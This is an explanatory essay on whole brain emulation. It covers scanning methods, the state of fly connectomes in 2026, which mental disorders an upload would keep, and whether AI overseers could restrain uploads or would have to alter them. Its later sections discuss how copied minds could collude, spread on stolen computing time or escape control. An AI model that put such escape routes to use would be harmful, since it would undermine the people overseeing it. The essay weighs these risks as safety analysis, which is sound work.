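# Could Uploaded Human Minds Stay Intact Under AI Oversight, or Would Dangerous Traits Have to Be Removed?

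## What an uploaded mind is and why anyone would want to alter one

An uploaded mind, or emulation, is software that reproduces the workings of a particular person's brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. Researchers call the effort to build one whole brain emulation. Nobody has emulated a human brain or, by a strict standard, even a worm's. A faithful copy would keep the original's temper, grudges and illnesses along with the memories and talents, and whoever ran the software could duplicate it, speed it up or connect it to other machines. Someone would have to decide whether to leave such a mind as it is and have an AI system watch it, or to change it.

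*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a technical survey of the field, distinguishes a simulation, which matches a system's outputs by any means, from an emulation, which matches them by going through the same internal steps at some chosen level of detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on a person's diary, which could write new entries in the right style. If asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, the model would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would either recall the memory or report that it had none. Similarly, a chatbot could imitate the way a violent man talks, but an emulation of him would also have whatever it was in his brain that made him violent.

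### From a brain to a running program

The best-developed route to an emulation destroys the original brain. Technicians preserve the tissue's structure with chemicals, then cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick. They photograph each section with an electron microscope, which can show single synapses, the junctions where one nerve cell signals to the next. A newer method swells the tissue in a gel to around twenty times its size, so that much simpler light microscopes are sufficient.

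Software traces each cell's branches through the images from slice to slice, and people correct the places where it has fused two cells or lost a branch. The result is a connectome, a complete wiring map. Linssen and Koene (2025) point out in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* that if memories lie in the pattern of connections, any that the software misses could erase or distort those memories, in which case the upload would have a kind of amnesia.

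A wiring map shows which cells connect and at how many points. It does not show how strong the signal is at each contact, how that strength changes with learning, or how dopamine affects the circuit. Modellers have to fill in these properties by other means, and the results can be rough. In the best-known model of a fruit fly's brain, which Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024, each neuron accumulates current, fires at a threshold and resets. The modellers weighted each connection by counting its synapses, and they gave every neuron the same threshold because nobody can measure all the thresholds individually.

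The last step is to run the model, which needs a body to sense and act through. Programmers connect it to a robot or a virtual body. The body's senses send signals to the model, the model controls the muscles, and each movement changes what the senses pick up next.

Learning is probably the hardest part to emulate. A model with fixed synapses can respond to the world for a short while but cannot form memories. The rules by which real synapses change over hours and days are poorly understood, partly because the microscopes that can see synapses can image a piece of tissue only once. The online essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026) argues that slightly wrong rules would more likely produce a recognisable person than gibberish, but that the person's learning, emotional control and personality would have drifted, much as they do under long-term drug use. An emulation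 could therefore differ from the original person without anyone having chosen to alter it.

### Where the technology stands in late 2026

The fruit fly is the most advanced case. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald et al., 2024) maps the whole brain of an adult female, with about 140,000 neurons and some 50 million synapses. On 3 September 2026, an international team published a map of the male that also includes the nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord. The new map covers more than 166,000 neurons (Live Science, *New map of a male fly central nervous system*) and allows the two sexes to be compared synapse by synapse (MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology, *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, 2026).

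In March 2026 the San Francisco startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and eats. Early coverage, such as The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, repeated the company's boldest description. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. The team joined Shiu's brain model to an existing virtual body and exchanged signals between the two every 15 milliseconds. A handful of the brain's output neurons set things like speed and direction, and separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. The engineers compare this to knowing the positions of a car's steering wheel and accelerator without modelling the engine. They chose partly by hand how nerve signals translate into movement. The fly cannot learn, and plasticity,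 hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing.

Press coverage of the fly has repeatedly cited a figure of 91 percent. According to *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, the figure comes from Shiu's earlier model and is a narrower measure than fidelity. It is the share of correct predictions among the 164 that experimenters could test, all about feeding or cleaning the antennae. The article adds that by mid-October Eon had published no peer-reviewed paper on the combined system.

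Lifelike movement is weak evidence that a simulated brain works like the original. Bing Brunton's group at the University of Washington connected a model of a nematode worm's 302-neuron nervous system to a virtual fly body and trained a small network to translate between them, and the fly walked. Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, conceded in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that the company's own fly is "not a full blown copy of a fly". Similarly, if an upload talked like the dead person, that would not show that it worked like them.

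Little of what would be needed to upload a human mind exists yet. The largest piece of human brain imaged at the level of synapses is about one cubic millimetre, removed during epilepsy surgery. It holds roughly 16,000 cells, and the first release included 104 that people had checked, which took more than three and a half hours per cell. A whole brain has 86 billion neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that scanning one within a decade would take some 30,000 electron microscopes working in parallel. Programs have already simulated 86 billion model neurons. One ran on about 14,000 graphics processors in China, between 65 and 119 times slower than real time. It tested the hardware but did not reproduce any particular person's brain, since its builders inferred the wiring from brain scans far too coarse to show a single cell.

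Zanichelli and colleagues also think it will never be possible to record every neuron in a living human brain. That affects how much could be recovered from a preserved one. In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) asked 312 neuroscientists how likely it was that a preserved animal brain could, in theory, be turned into an emulation with the animal's long-term memories. The median answer was 40 percent, or 62 percent if researchers had also made detailed recordings from the same brain while the animal was alive. For humans, the lower figure looks like the relevant one.

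Human emulation is not in sight on current methods, and forecasts of when it might arrive lie far apart:

| Source | Expected date for a human emulation |
| --- | --- |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, survey of late 2024 | 10% chance by about 2075, even odds by about 2125 |
| Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, January 2026 | "likely in the next few decades" |
| Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, May 2026 | "likely a few decades away" |
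| *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, 2026 | Unlikely before human-level AI, then about a year or more after it |

The two middle rows are not independent, because Max Schons, who led the work on the 2025 report, wrote the first, and the second is a news article about that report. Only 7 to 12 percent of the people invited to take the survey replied, which weakens its results. Costs are also falling so fast that any long-range date is unreliable. In 2023 a Wellcome Trust report estimated that a full mouse wiring map would take up to 17 years and billions of dollars of human checking; Schons now thinks about five years and $100 million would be enough.

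The timing depends mostly on AI, which most of these dates barely take into account. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* argues that even a superintelligent system would have to wait while machines sliced, stained and imaged real tissue, and would want to succeed with a mouse before risking the only copy of a person. The essay's very optimistic estimate for this work is six months. If that is roughly right, AI capable of overseeing emulations would exist before any emulations did.

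### What software allows that a skull does not

If someone did get an emulation running, the mind would be a large body of data and a program that keeps updating it. Whoever controlled the computer could treat the mind much as people treat other files.

The people running an uploaded mind could pause it by halting the updates and saving the data. There is some reason to expect that a person would come through this unharmed. *Structural brain preservation* notes that in certain heart operations, surgeons cool the patient until the brain's electrical activity stops, and patients recover with little effect on long-term memory or personality. The operators could also copy the saved data and start both versions, which would begin identical and diverge once they had different experiences. They could change the mind's speed too, within hardware limits that would be tight at first. *Will whole brain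 emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that one emulation running at normal human speed would occupy 10,000 to 40,000 high-end graphics processors, so the early copies would be few.

Rollback, which resembles nothing in medicine, means restoring an emulation from a copy saved earlier. The restored version loses everything since the save, whether that is a traumatic afternoon, a new language or a slowly growing hatred.

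Operators could also read and change every parameter of an uploaded mind. Simulation software already has interfaces for reading a model's state while it runs, as Linssen and Koene describe. An operator could look up the strength of any synapse at any moment and change it without surgery or damage to cells.

An operator could have access to every parameter in an uploaded mind without knowing what each one does. Even with all of a human brain's 170 trillion or so synapses on display, the operator might have no idea which of them made their owner cruel, and so might not be able to simply turn down cruelty or rage. The fly modellers can inspect every number in their model, since they put them there, but they still have to run it to find out how it behaves. A fly has over 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, and Eon Systems cautions that these work in networks and do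 not each control a single behaviour. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that in models of the rodent brain, quite different combinations of settings can produce much the same activity. The same circuit can also produce quite different behaviour when its chemical surroundings change, as Eve Marder showed in lobsters decades ago.

### Restraint or alteration

The case for altering emulations starts from the fact that they would be people. *Whole brain emulation*, a profile by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, says that emulations would probably inherit human motives, a possible advantage over other kinds of AI, but adds that humans can be "untrustworthy, selfish, and cruel". The AI safety writer Roger Dearnaley argues on similar grounds that uploads are not aligned, meaning that nobody could count on them to act in the interests of others. Here, a dangerous trait is any lasting disposition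 that raises the chance of serious harm to other people, whether or not a psychiatrist would call it an illness.

One response is restraint, which limits what an emulation can do but leaves its dispositions unchanged. Similarly, some drivers with a record of drunk driving have an ignition lock that stops the car from starting if it detects alcohol on their breath, but doesn't reduce their craving for drink. Emulations would be restrained by an AI overseer, an AI system that watches them and can stop, limit or change them. To restrain an emulation, the overseer might refuse it network access, forbid copying, slow it down or pause it.

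The other response is alteration, which changes the dispositions of the emulation itself. The same driver might take a medicine that dulls the craving. In software, an operator would rewrite parameters. The most ambitious version is trait removal, which aims to delete one dangerous trait and leave the rest of the mind as it was.

An overseer has to recognise danger and act in time for as long as the emulation runs, but it doesn't need to understand why the emulation is dangerous. Trait removal, if it worked, might need doing only once, but it depends on the knowledge that access to the parameters doesn't provide. Rollback can count as oversight or alteration, depending on how far back it goes. Going back an hour to undo an accident would barely change a person's dispositions, but going back ten years, to before a trait developed, would remove the trait along with ten years of life, so it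 counts as alteration.

Altering an uploaded mind also raises the question of whether the result is the same person, and "same" can mean two things. Two new copies of a novel are the same in that they are exactly alike, but there are still two of them. A woman of eighty is not much like the girl she was at six, yet most people would say she is the same person. Philosophers call this second relation numerical identity, meaning being one and the same individual, and distinguish it from similarity. The distinction is sharper for software than in ordinary life. Two emulations started from one file are exactly alike but are still two, while a single emulation that has had its rage removed is less like its former self, and theories of personal identity disagree about whether it is still that person.

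## Which mental illnesses and harmful dispositions a copy would keep

An operator could remove a dangerous trait only if it had survived the copying. Krzanowski and Krzanowski (2023), in *Does whole brain emulation entail the emulation of mental disorders?*, argue that even a healthy person's liability to mental illness would survive. All mental functions are functions of the brain, and human brains are prone to disorder, so an emulation that reproduces whatever the brain does must be prone to disorder too. They consider the case of someone already ill too obvious to discuss, because an exact replica of a malfunctioning brain would malfunction.

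The argument is valid, but it depends mostly on how it defines a faithful copy. The first emulations would probably reproduce some features of a brain well and others badly. Whether a copy keeps a mental illness also depends on where the illness lies, since some begin outside the brain. For example, an underactive thyroid gland can cause depression, and an emulation of the patient's brain might recover once its builders supplied a normal level of simulated thyroid hormone.

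### Where a disorder lies

Lasting dispositions seem to depend largely on which nerve cells connect and how strongly, so a scan should preserve habits, learned fears and grudges about as well as it preserves memories. A scan too crude to preserve a person's cruelty would probably lose much else about that person too.

Brain chemistry is harder to copy because a wiring map leaves most of it out. Cells respond to neuromodulators, chemical signals such as dopamine and serotonin, through proteins called receptors. Electron microscopes reveal little about which receptors a synapse has, as Zanichelli and colleagues point out, although swelling the tissue can preserve molecular labels. In their 2008 roadmap, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute call it "probably crucial" to model all these chemical influences, because they affect mood, learning and perception.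 If modellers filled the gaps with typical values, the copy of someone with unusual dopamine signalling would have average signalling instead. Some symptoms might disappear, and new ones might appear, because the person's wiring had developed around the old chemistry.

An emulation might not include genes at all. Most participants in the workshop behind the roadmap thought it would need, at most, to track the concentrations of transmitters and other small molecules inside cells. Proteins and gene activity would be included only in a more detailed emulation. Without that detail, an emulation would keep an inherited risk that had already shaped the brain's wiring but lose one that had not yet taken effect. Huntington's disease, which a single faulty gene causes, kills brain cells and often makes people irritable or aggressive in middle age. An emulation made when a carrier was twenty-five should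 never develop the disease unless the software also simulated the dying cells, but one made at fifty would keep the existing damage.

Hormones come from the body, so the builders would have to supply them and choose their levels. The roadmap rates the body's chemistry as "somewhat likely" to be necessary and relatively simple to model compared with the brain. But testosterone, cortisol and thyroid hormone all affect mood or behaviour, so an engineer who picked convenient values would alter the person a little.

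A scan of preserved tissue would also miss the brain's activity at the time. The roadmap predicts that the person would have amnesia for the period just before the scan but would otherwise come back. A short temper would therefore remain, even though a burst of rage during the scan would be lost. A state that lasts for weeks could become permanent, because the tissue might record a temporary change in receptors and the model might lack the processes that normally reverse it.

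### Four disorders in a copy

No experiment shows how copying would affect a human mental disorder. Predictions about particular disorders are inferences from what psychiatrists know about living patients, and much of that is unsettled.

People with recurrent depression have episodes lasting weeks or months, with recovery in between. Part of their vulnerability seems to be learned, such as a habit of reading every setback as proof of worthlessness, and a faithful emulation would keep it. Another part involves the body, through poor sleep, inflammation and the stress hormone cortisol, which the adrenal glands release. If the builders held simulated cortisol steady, the emulation might have milder episodes, but it might also react too weakly to a real emergency. Someone scanned during an episode could wake up in one, and might stay there if the model left out the slow processes by which people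 recover. A patient on antidepressants would in effect stop taking them abruptly unless the builders simulated the drug.

Schizophrenia combines hallucinations and delusions with a loss of motivation and mental sharpness. On average, patients produce too much dopamine in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, and post-mortem tissue shows fewer synapses in parts of the cortex. A scan would show the missing synapses, so an emulation would keep whatever symptoms they cause. The scan probably wouldn't show the excess dopamine, and if modellers filled in average values, the voices might fade while the lack of motivation stayed, which is roughly what happens to many patients on antipsychotic drugs. An established delusion could outlast the chemistry that produced it, because a man who has believed for ten years that his neighbours are poisoning him remembers a great deal that he takes for evidence.

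An addicted brain adapts to the drug, so stopping causes withdrawal, and it also learns to crave the drug at the sight of a certain bar or friend. The adaptation depends heavily on receptors, and much of it wears off within weeks of stopping, but the learned craving can return after years. A copy that reproduced both would wake up in withdrawal because its simulated blood would contain no drug. A copy with average receptor settings might skip the withdrawal but would still have the craving, possibly for a drug that didn't exist in its new world.

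Psychopathy, a personality pattern of shallow emotion, deceit and lack of remorse, would probably copy more completely than any of these. Its traits are fairly stable in adults rather than episodic, and no single chemical is known to explain them. Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* that most research supports treating psychopathy as an extreme of normal personality rather than a separate condition. Brain-imaging studies have linked it to weak responses to other people's fear and weak connections with the front of the brain, although the results vary considerably. If psychopathy is spread through the same brain circuits that make other people warm or cold, a faithful emulation would have it.

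### Disorders an emulation could acquire

*Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018), a paper about whom to upload first, assumes that an emulation would inherit the original's traits and then develop through its own experiences. Some of those experiences would be unlike anything a human has had, and the emulation of a healthy person could become mentally ill.

Faults in the copy are the most predictable cause of disorder. Krzanowski and Krzanowski list them as a second source, alongside what the original brain contributes. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* reports that early scans might produce brain-damaged emulations whom somebody would have to look after. BioEdge quotes a passage in which Sandberg considers patients with no realistic chance of a cure. In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), he proposes that people should assume an emulation can have the same mental states as the original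 and treat it accordingly, so a distressed emulation would be a patient whatever its engineers thought of its code.

Damage to the lower part of the frontal lobes can make a considerate person impulsive and indifferent to consequences while leaving memory and intelligence largely intact. A copying error in the same place might therefore create a dangerous trait that the original person never had. Tests of memory alone would miss the fault, because the emulation could still recognise its family and recall its childhood.

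According to Gizmodo's account of Sandberg's paper, a poor virtual body might cause problems of its own, and the simulated world might be too boring. Many amputees feel pain in a limb they no longer have, which shows that a brain can react badly when expected signals stop. If an emulation's builders left out the constant signals from the heart, lungs and gut, it would be missing far more than a limb and might feel unreal or detached from itself, which psychiatrists call depersonalisation. This is conjecture, because nobody has ever lost all those signals at once while awake and able to describe the effect.

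Prisoners in solitary confinement have high rates of anxiety, depression and self-harm, although many were unwell before they went in. A fast emulation could be isolated even in conversation. If it ran at a hundred times normal speed, a reply that took a friend one minute would take 100 minutes by the emulation's clock. Gizmodo's account raises the question of whether emulations would have a right to run in real time. Company from other emulations running at the same speed would help, if there were any.

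At that speed, an emulation would also live a century in each calendar year. The oldest person on record reached 122, so nobody knows what three hundred years of experience would do to a human personality. The emulation might become rigid or lose interest in everything, or it might be fine. The first emulations would probably run too slowly for the problem to arise.

It is even harder to predict how an emulation would react to discovering that it is a copy. Because of the expected amnesia, it might remember agreeing to the procedure but not the procedure itself, and would have to take other people's word for what had happened. Some severely ill patients have Cotard's syndrome, the delusion that they are dead. A psychiatrist could hardly diagnose it in an emulation from that belief alone, because the original might be dead. People who had spent years thinking about being copied would presumably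 cope better than someone whose relatives had arranged it.

### How little of the violence illness explains

Most people will have a mental disorder at some point. Suokas, Niemi and colleagues (2025), in *Lifetime incidence and age of onset of mental disorders*, followed the whole population of Finland from 2000 to 2020 and estimated that 76.7 percent of women and 69.7 percent of men would receive a diagnosis by the age of 100. Without dementia and other disorders that have a known physical cause, the figures fall to 69.3 and 62.7 percent. Estimates elsewhere depend on the method. Large surveys that ask people about their past find that about half have had a disorder by 75, while a study of people born in New Zealand, which Suokas and colleagues cite, found 86 percent by 45. By any of these estimates, a policy of removing mental illness from uploads would apply to about half of people or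 more, most commonly for anxiety.

Very few people with severe mental illness are dangerous. *The economic impact of violence perpetration in severe mental illness* (Senior, Fazel and Tsiachristas, 2020) counts schizophrenia, related psychoses and bipolar disorder as severe mental illness. It estimates that people with these conditions committed about 240,000 of the 4.5 million violent incidents in England and Wales in 2015–16, or 5.3 percent, with a wide uncertainty range of 120,000 to 450,000. These figures include incidents that never led to a conviction.

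A cure would prevent less than the full 5.3 percent. People with severe mental illness make up about 1.1 percent of the population in this model, so they commit violence at roughly five times the rate of everyone else. If the illness caused all of that extra risk, curing it would bring them down to the ordinary rate. About a fifth of their violence would remain, and the cure would prevent a little over 4 percent of all incidents. That agrees with an American estimate, reported in Medical Xpress (2021), that mental illness accounts for 3 to 5 percent of violent acts.

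The risk is still real, particularly for men. A Danish study of people aged 15 to 31, summarised in the National Elf Service's *Mental illness is linked to being a victim and/or perpetrator of violence*, found that 8.17 percent of men and 1.86 percent of women were convicted of a violent crime within five years of a first diagnosis of any mental disorder. The risk also varies by diagnosis. *Absolute risks of self-harm and interpersonal violence by diagnostic category* found that 13.5 percent of men with schizophrenia or a related disorder committed violence within ten years of first leaving a psychiatric hospital, compared with 17.9 percent of all the men discharged and around a quarter of those with substance misuse disorders.

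Illness plays a larger part in killings. Senior and colleagues cite a pooled estimate that the odds of committing homicide are nearly twenty times higher for people with schizophrenia and related disorders than for the general population. But homicide is rare, and people without these disorders still commit most of it. According to *Judgments of predictability, preventability and causation of mental health homicides in England*, people with any mental disorder committed an estimated 11 percent of homicides between 2012 and 2022.

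Personality disorders account for more violence than psychosis does. Chow, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Personality disorders, violence and antisocial behaviour*, attribute 13.0 percent of violent incidents to antisocial personality disorder, a lasting pattern of disregard for other people's rights, and 3.0 percent to borderline personality disorder, which involves unstable moods and relationships. The 13.0 percent figure is partly circular, because repeated fights and assaults count towards the diagnosis. Antisocial personality disorder raised the odds of violence almost elevenfold in studies that did not adjust for alcohol and drug misuse, but only about fourfold in studies that did.

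Even on generous assumptions, most violence would remain. Severe mental illness accounts for about 4 percent of violence, and adding both personality disorders brings the share to about a fifth, even with people who have more than one diagnosis counted twice. The sum is rough because the figures come from different countries and methods, but only a large error would change the conclusion.

Psychopathy is no better a guide to who is dangerous. Sanz-García and colleagues pooled 15 studies of 11,497 adults outside prisons and clinics and found a prevalence of 4.5 percent, but only 1.2 percent with the strictest measure, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised. A rater using the checklist scores 20 items from an interview and the person's records, and usually applies the label at 30 points out of 40. Looser measures include self-report questionnaires. *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample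 of Spanish adults* cites some studies with rates as high as 21 percent in certain groups. An operator removing psychopathy from uploads could therefore alter about one person in eighty or several times as many, depending on the test.

Many of those people would never have hurt anyone. Hervey Cleckley, the psychiatrist who shaped the modern idea of psychopathy in the 1940s, held that some psychopaths never commit a crime and that many criminals are not psychopaths. The checklist makes psychopathy harder to separate from criminality, because its developers tested it on prisoners and counted juvenile delinquency and breaking parole toward the score.

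Much of the remaining danger comes from ordinary dispositions in bad circumstances. *Beyond mental illness*, an analysis of a representative sample of 34,653 people in the US, found that serious mental illness had the weakest link to severe violence of any factor in its combined model. Anger, a sense of being under threat, recent divorce, money trouble, being a victim and substance abuse together explained the connection between illness and violence. An emulation would keep the anger and sense of threat but would be sober unless someone simulated alcohol, so some people might be less dangerous as uploads than they were in life, even without alteration.

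### Traits people reject and traits they endorse

Two people can have equally alarming thoughts and take opposite views of them. Some new parents with obsessive-compulsive disorder have recurring images of stabbing their baby. The images horrify them, and they may hide the kitchen knives or refuse to be alone with the child. Clinicians call such thoughts ego-dystonic, meaning that they conflict with how the person wants to be. Another person may look down on almost everyone and think they are right to. Clinicians call this contempt ego-syntonic, meaning that it fits how the person wants to be.

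Whether a person rejects or endorses a dangerous trait affects both the risk and how they would likely respond to an offer to remove it. Parents with obsessions of this kind very rarely act on them, and would be glad to lose them. People who endorse their contempt have less reason to hold back and may see nothing to treat. Psychopathy tends towards the second pattern almost by definition, since Cleckley's description includes a lack of remorse or shame. But rejecting a trait doesn't guarantee safety, since a man may hate his own temper and apologise sincerely after every assault, yet keep committing them.

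People with the same diagnosis can have different attitudes toward their condition. One heavy drinker wants to stop wanting alcohol, while another thinks the problem is that other people make a fuss. A person's attitude can also change. During a manic episode, many people with bipolar disorder feel that their plans are brilliant and their irritation is justified, but a month later they are appalled by both. An emulation made from a scan taken during mania would probably defend the state that the original person had spent years trying to avoid.

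Few studies have asked people with strong antisocial traits whether they would like to lose them. In personality surveys, callous or deceitful people tend to judge those qualities less harshly than others do, but they do not generally admire them, and some say they would like to be kinder. This wish appears to be weaker than an anxious person's wish to be calm, and the evidence for it comes mostly from volunteers, who may differ a good deal from violent offenders. Offenders also have reasons to say they want to change, such as parole, and some are practised liars. Their behaviour may be better evidence, and those with high psychopathy scores drop out of treatment programmes more often than other offenders. If operators offered trait removal only to emulations that asked for it, many requests would probably come from people with frightening thoughts they were never going to act on.

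## Why ordinary human faults become more dangerous in software, and how well danger can be predicted

Most people who crave power or hold grudges do limited damage because other people can stop them. Roger Dearnaley (2023), in *3. Uploading*, argues that other people could not stop an uploaded mind in the same way. In his view, people do not reliably act in one another's interests, and the law restrains them only while their abilities are roughly equal. An emulation that could think faster, copy itself and improve itself would end that equality. Dearnaley concludes that uploading is a lot more dangerous than AI, and that nobody should trust an emulation of even the best person with superhuman abilities.

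Dearnaley counts an agent as aligned only if it has no selfish desires and wants nothing except the good of others. People are not aligned with one another by this standard, which even devoted parents don't meet. Most people fail it and still never seriously hurt anyone, so how they would behave if nobody could stop them matters more. Dearnaley's evidence on this is the record of autocrats such as Stalin, which he admits may be a biased sample.

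Dictators are surely a biased sample, since people rarely become dictators without badly wanting power. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) links some of the greatest catastrophes in history to dictators with highly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits. If those traits caused most of the harm, refusing to upload such people would remove much of the risk. If power corrupts almost anyone, choosing kinder people would help much less. Hereditary monarchs are probably the nearest thing to a fair test, because they came to power by birth. Many were mediocre rather than monstrous, but few had power that nobody could check.

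The step about the law seems weaker. Order depends less on citizens being equals than on the state being stronger than any of them. Billionaires and large companies get away with more than other people do, as Dearnaley would predict, but they don't usually overthrow governments. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) points out that many groups could seize power by acting together but rarely do. For example, short people could kill all the tall people tonight, but they would have to wonder who would be killed next week, and many of them have tall friends. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, so Hanson would let emulations live, work and trade among everyone else.

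This is less reassuring if the emulations are copies of one mind. Rebels have to trust one another, and a thousand copies of the same angry man might trust each other. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that copies with identical, stable motives could act together even without a law to enforce their agreements.

### What speed, copying and self-improvement each add

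An emulation running at a hundred times normal speed would have a hundred days to think about each day's events. That would help with anything it could do at a keyboard, such as planning a fraud or looking for flaws in software. It would help much less with plans that depend on deliveries, building work or other people's replies. Human police could not keep up, but other emulations or AI systems running at the same speed could. Speed would probably matter little at first if a single emulation needs tens of thousands of processors just to run at normal speed.

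Copying looks more serious. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* warns that if emulations are fast and easy to copy, one uploaded brain could become a vast population. A human planning a large crime has to recruit accomplices, any of whom might refuse or go to the police, whereas an upload's copies would start with the same grievance and plan.

Copying also changes how risk is spread. Suppose one person in a hundred is dangerous. Emulations of a million different people would include about 10,000 dangerous ones, and the other 990,000 could help contain them. A million copies of one person picked at random would have a 99 percent chance of including no dangerous emulations and a 1 percent chance of including a million. The average number of dangerous emulations is the same, but in the bad case there would be no safe copies to help contain the rest. Copies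 would diverge as they had different experiences, so this difference would shrink over time. The same arithmetic applies to milder faults, such as overconfidence, that no screening programme would look for.

Self-improvement is the least certain of the three. Dearnaley imagines someone who has reached an IQ of 1,000 at the mercy of a rival with Stalin's morals and an IQ of 10,000. Those numbers are meaningless on a real IQ scale, and he concedes that large upgrades may be very hard. Anna Salamon, in the talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, compares the brain to "spaghetti code", a program so tangled that changing one part disrupts others. But anyone who could copy an emulation could try changes blindly and keep whatever worked. Shulman expects most such experiments to leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill.

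Dearnaley's argument does not depend on self-improvement, because copying alone could turn one person's ordinary faults into a large problem. His remedies apply mostly to these added powers. He would forbid most of them, or allow them only to emulations that accept a condition such as losing their mental privacy, being altered to make them more aligned, or living under close supervision by a capable AI. Under his approach, someone content to live as a single copy at normal speed might need no alteration and little more monitoring than a biological person.

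### Whether human motives make emulations safer than other AI

Salamon, presenting joint work with Shulman, takes a more favourable view of emulations. They would be relatively well understood and have human values, so people could design laws and safeguards for them before the technology arrived. Whoever led the race could also use the emulations' extra thinking time to work on safety. At a thousandfold speed-up, a four-year lead over the nearest rival would give the leader's emulations 4,000 years of work.

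Dearnaley disagrees, and thinks that uploading people before an aligned AI exists is more likely to end in disaster than developing AI without uploading anyone. He thinks aligning an AI would be very hard, but giving emulations equally selfless motives would be harder, and someone would also have to persuade them all to accept the change. He grants that most people, because they have a conscience, are less badly misaligned than an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. An emulation could easily be safer than a badly designed AI but more dangerous than the person it came from.

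Human motives are a "known quantity" only in human conditions, with one body, one lifetime and neighbours of similar strength. Nobody has seen how they work at a hundred times the speed or in a crowd of identical copies. Salamon doesn't regard a world of emulations as stable either. Emulated researchers could design more powerful AI sooner than human ones, and competition could wear away the values that made emulations attractive. The argument for building emulations before AI has also lost most of its practical force now that AI is so far ahead.

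The danger of emulation may depend on how fast computers are when it arrives. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) conclude that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. Hanson had made a similar point twenty years earlier. Computers would keep improving during any delay, so a later start would give the first few emulations a bigger advantage over everyone who followed.

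Eckersley and Sandberg also suggest, less confidently, that scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them may be safer, because more emulations would then exist at the start. Presumably, if many scans were already on file when neuroscientists learned the last thing they needed to run them, many different people could be emulated at once and no single one would get far ahead.

Eckersley and Sandberg's other main concern is computer security. If owners can keep control of their processors, an emulation has to pay for the computing time each copy uses, and emulation looks comparatively safe. If processing time is easy to steal, a dangerous emulation could spread by running copies on stolen time. Whether researchers should publish their methods also depends on security. Openness would make emulation safer if computers are secure, but could make things worse if they are deeply insecure.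 Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favour openness. Any ban on copying would also be only as effective as the computers' security.

### Selection among copies

A population of emulations could become more dangerous even if no individual mind changed. If operators copy some emulations more often than others, the traits of the most-copied ones become more common. Suppose one emulation in a thousand belongs to a lineage that grows 10 percent more than the rest in each round of copying. After 100 rounds, that lineage makes up about 93 percent of the population. Those rounds might take weeks, compared with well over two thousand years for 100 human generations.

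Hanson describes how a labour market could produce this effect. He imagines an emulated contract lawyer who agrees to be copied whenever the copy could earn enough for a life worth living. Copies of her would keep entering the profession until wages fell to the lowest level she would accept. Most other lawyers would then be out of work, and a large share of those still working would be her copies. Hanson thinks billions of copies of the first few dozen people uploaded might fill almost all jobs. These would be capable people willing to work for very little, and their values would come to dominate. Lenders could speed this up by seeking candidates with the most extreme and pliable values.

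Shulman thinks the pressure would go further and favour emulations that accept their own deletion. An employer could save a worker at her most alert, start a fresh copy for each short task and delete it afterwards. He estimates that this could multiply output severalfold, so emulations that objected would struggle to compete. He also expects "superorganisms" to emerge, groups of related copies whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. A government could staff its army and police with copies made from one saved, loyal emulation, replacing each copy before it had time to develop doubts. It might also start wars that other governments would avoid, because its emulations would consider losing 90 percent of their number to retaliation no worse than routine deletion.

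Compliance would not look dangerous in any one of these emulations, because a compliant person seldom hurts anyone on their own initiative, but a million compliant emulations could do great harm for whoever gave the orders. Which traits became more common would depend on who controlled the copying. Employers would tend to favour obedience, while emulations that could buy or steal the computing time to copy themselves might spread because they were ruthless.

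In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a blog post replying to Shulman, Hanson argues that Shulman overstates the pressure towards loyalty, because property rights, contracts and trade would bring most of the same gains. For example, an emulation could agree before copying that the copy's life would end when it could no longer pay its way. This would select for people who accept such terms peacefully, but probably much less strongly than it would take to produce devotion to a group. Hanson adds that evolution has already fitted human minds for loyal teams, so pushing them further would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility.

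Nobody has data on this. Hanson seems right that the strongest version of the argument needs more support than Shulman provides, but even weak selection adds up over many rounds, as the 10 percent example shows. Limiting how many copies anyone could make of one person might prevent this effect, but removing dangerous traits from individual emulations would not.

### Whether uploading would attract manipulative people

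The first people to be uploaded would not be a random sample. In *The dark path to eternal life*, Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues (2021) tested whether people with antisocial traits view mind uploading more favorably. They recruited 1,043 English speakers through the survey website Prolific and kept 1,007 after checks on attention, language and completion time.

Participants filled in the Short Dark Triad, a questionnaire with nine items each for Machiavellianism, psychopathy and narcissism. Machiavellianism means a cold, calculating readiness to manipulate others, and one of its items is "I like to use clever manipulation to get my way." Participants also judged 12 moral dilemmas about harming one person to save others. They then read a story about a neuroscientist whose tiny machines replace his brain cells one by one until his mind runs on a computer and his body collapses. Nine questions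 measured how much they approved of his actions.

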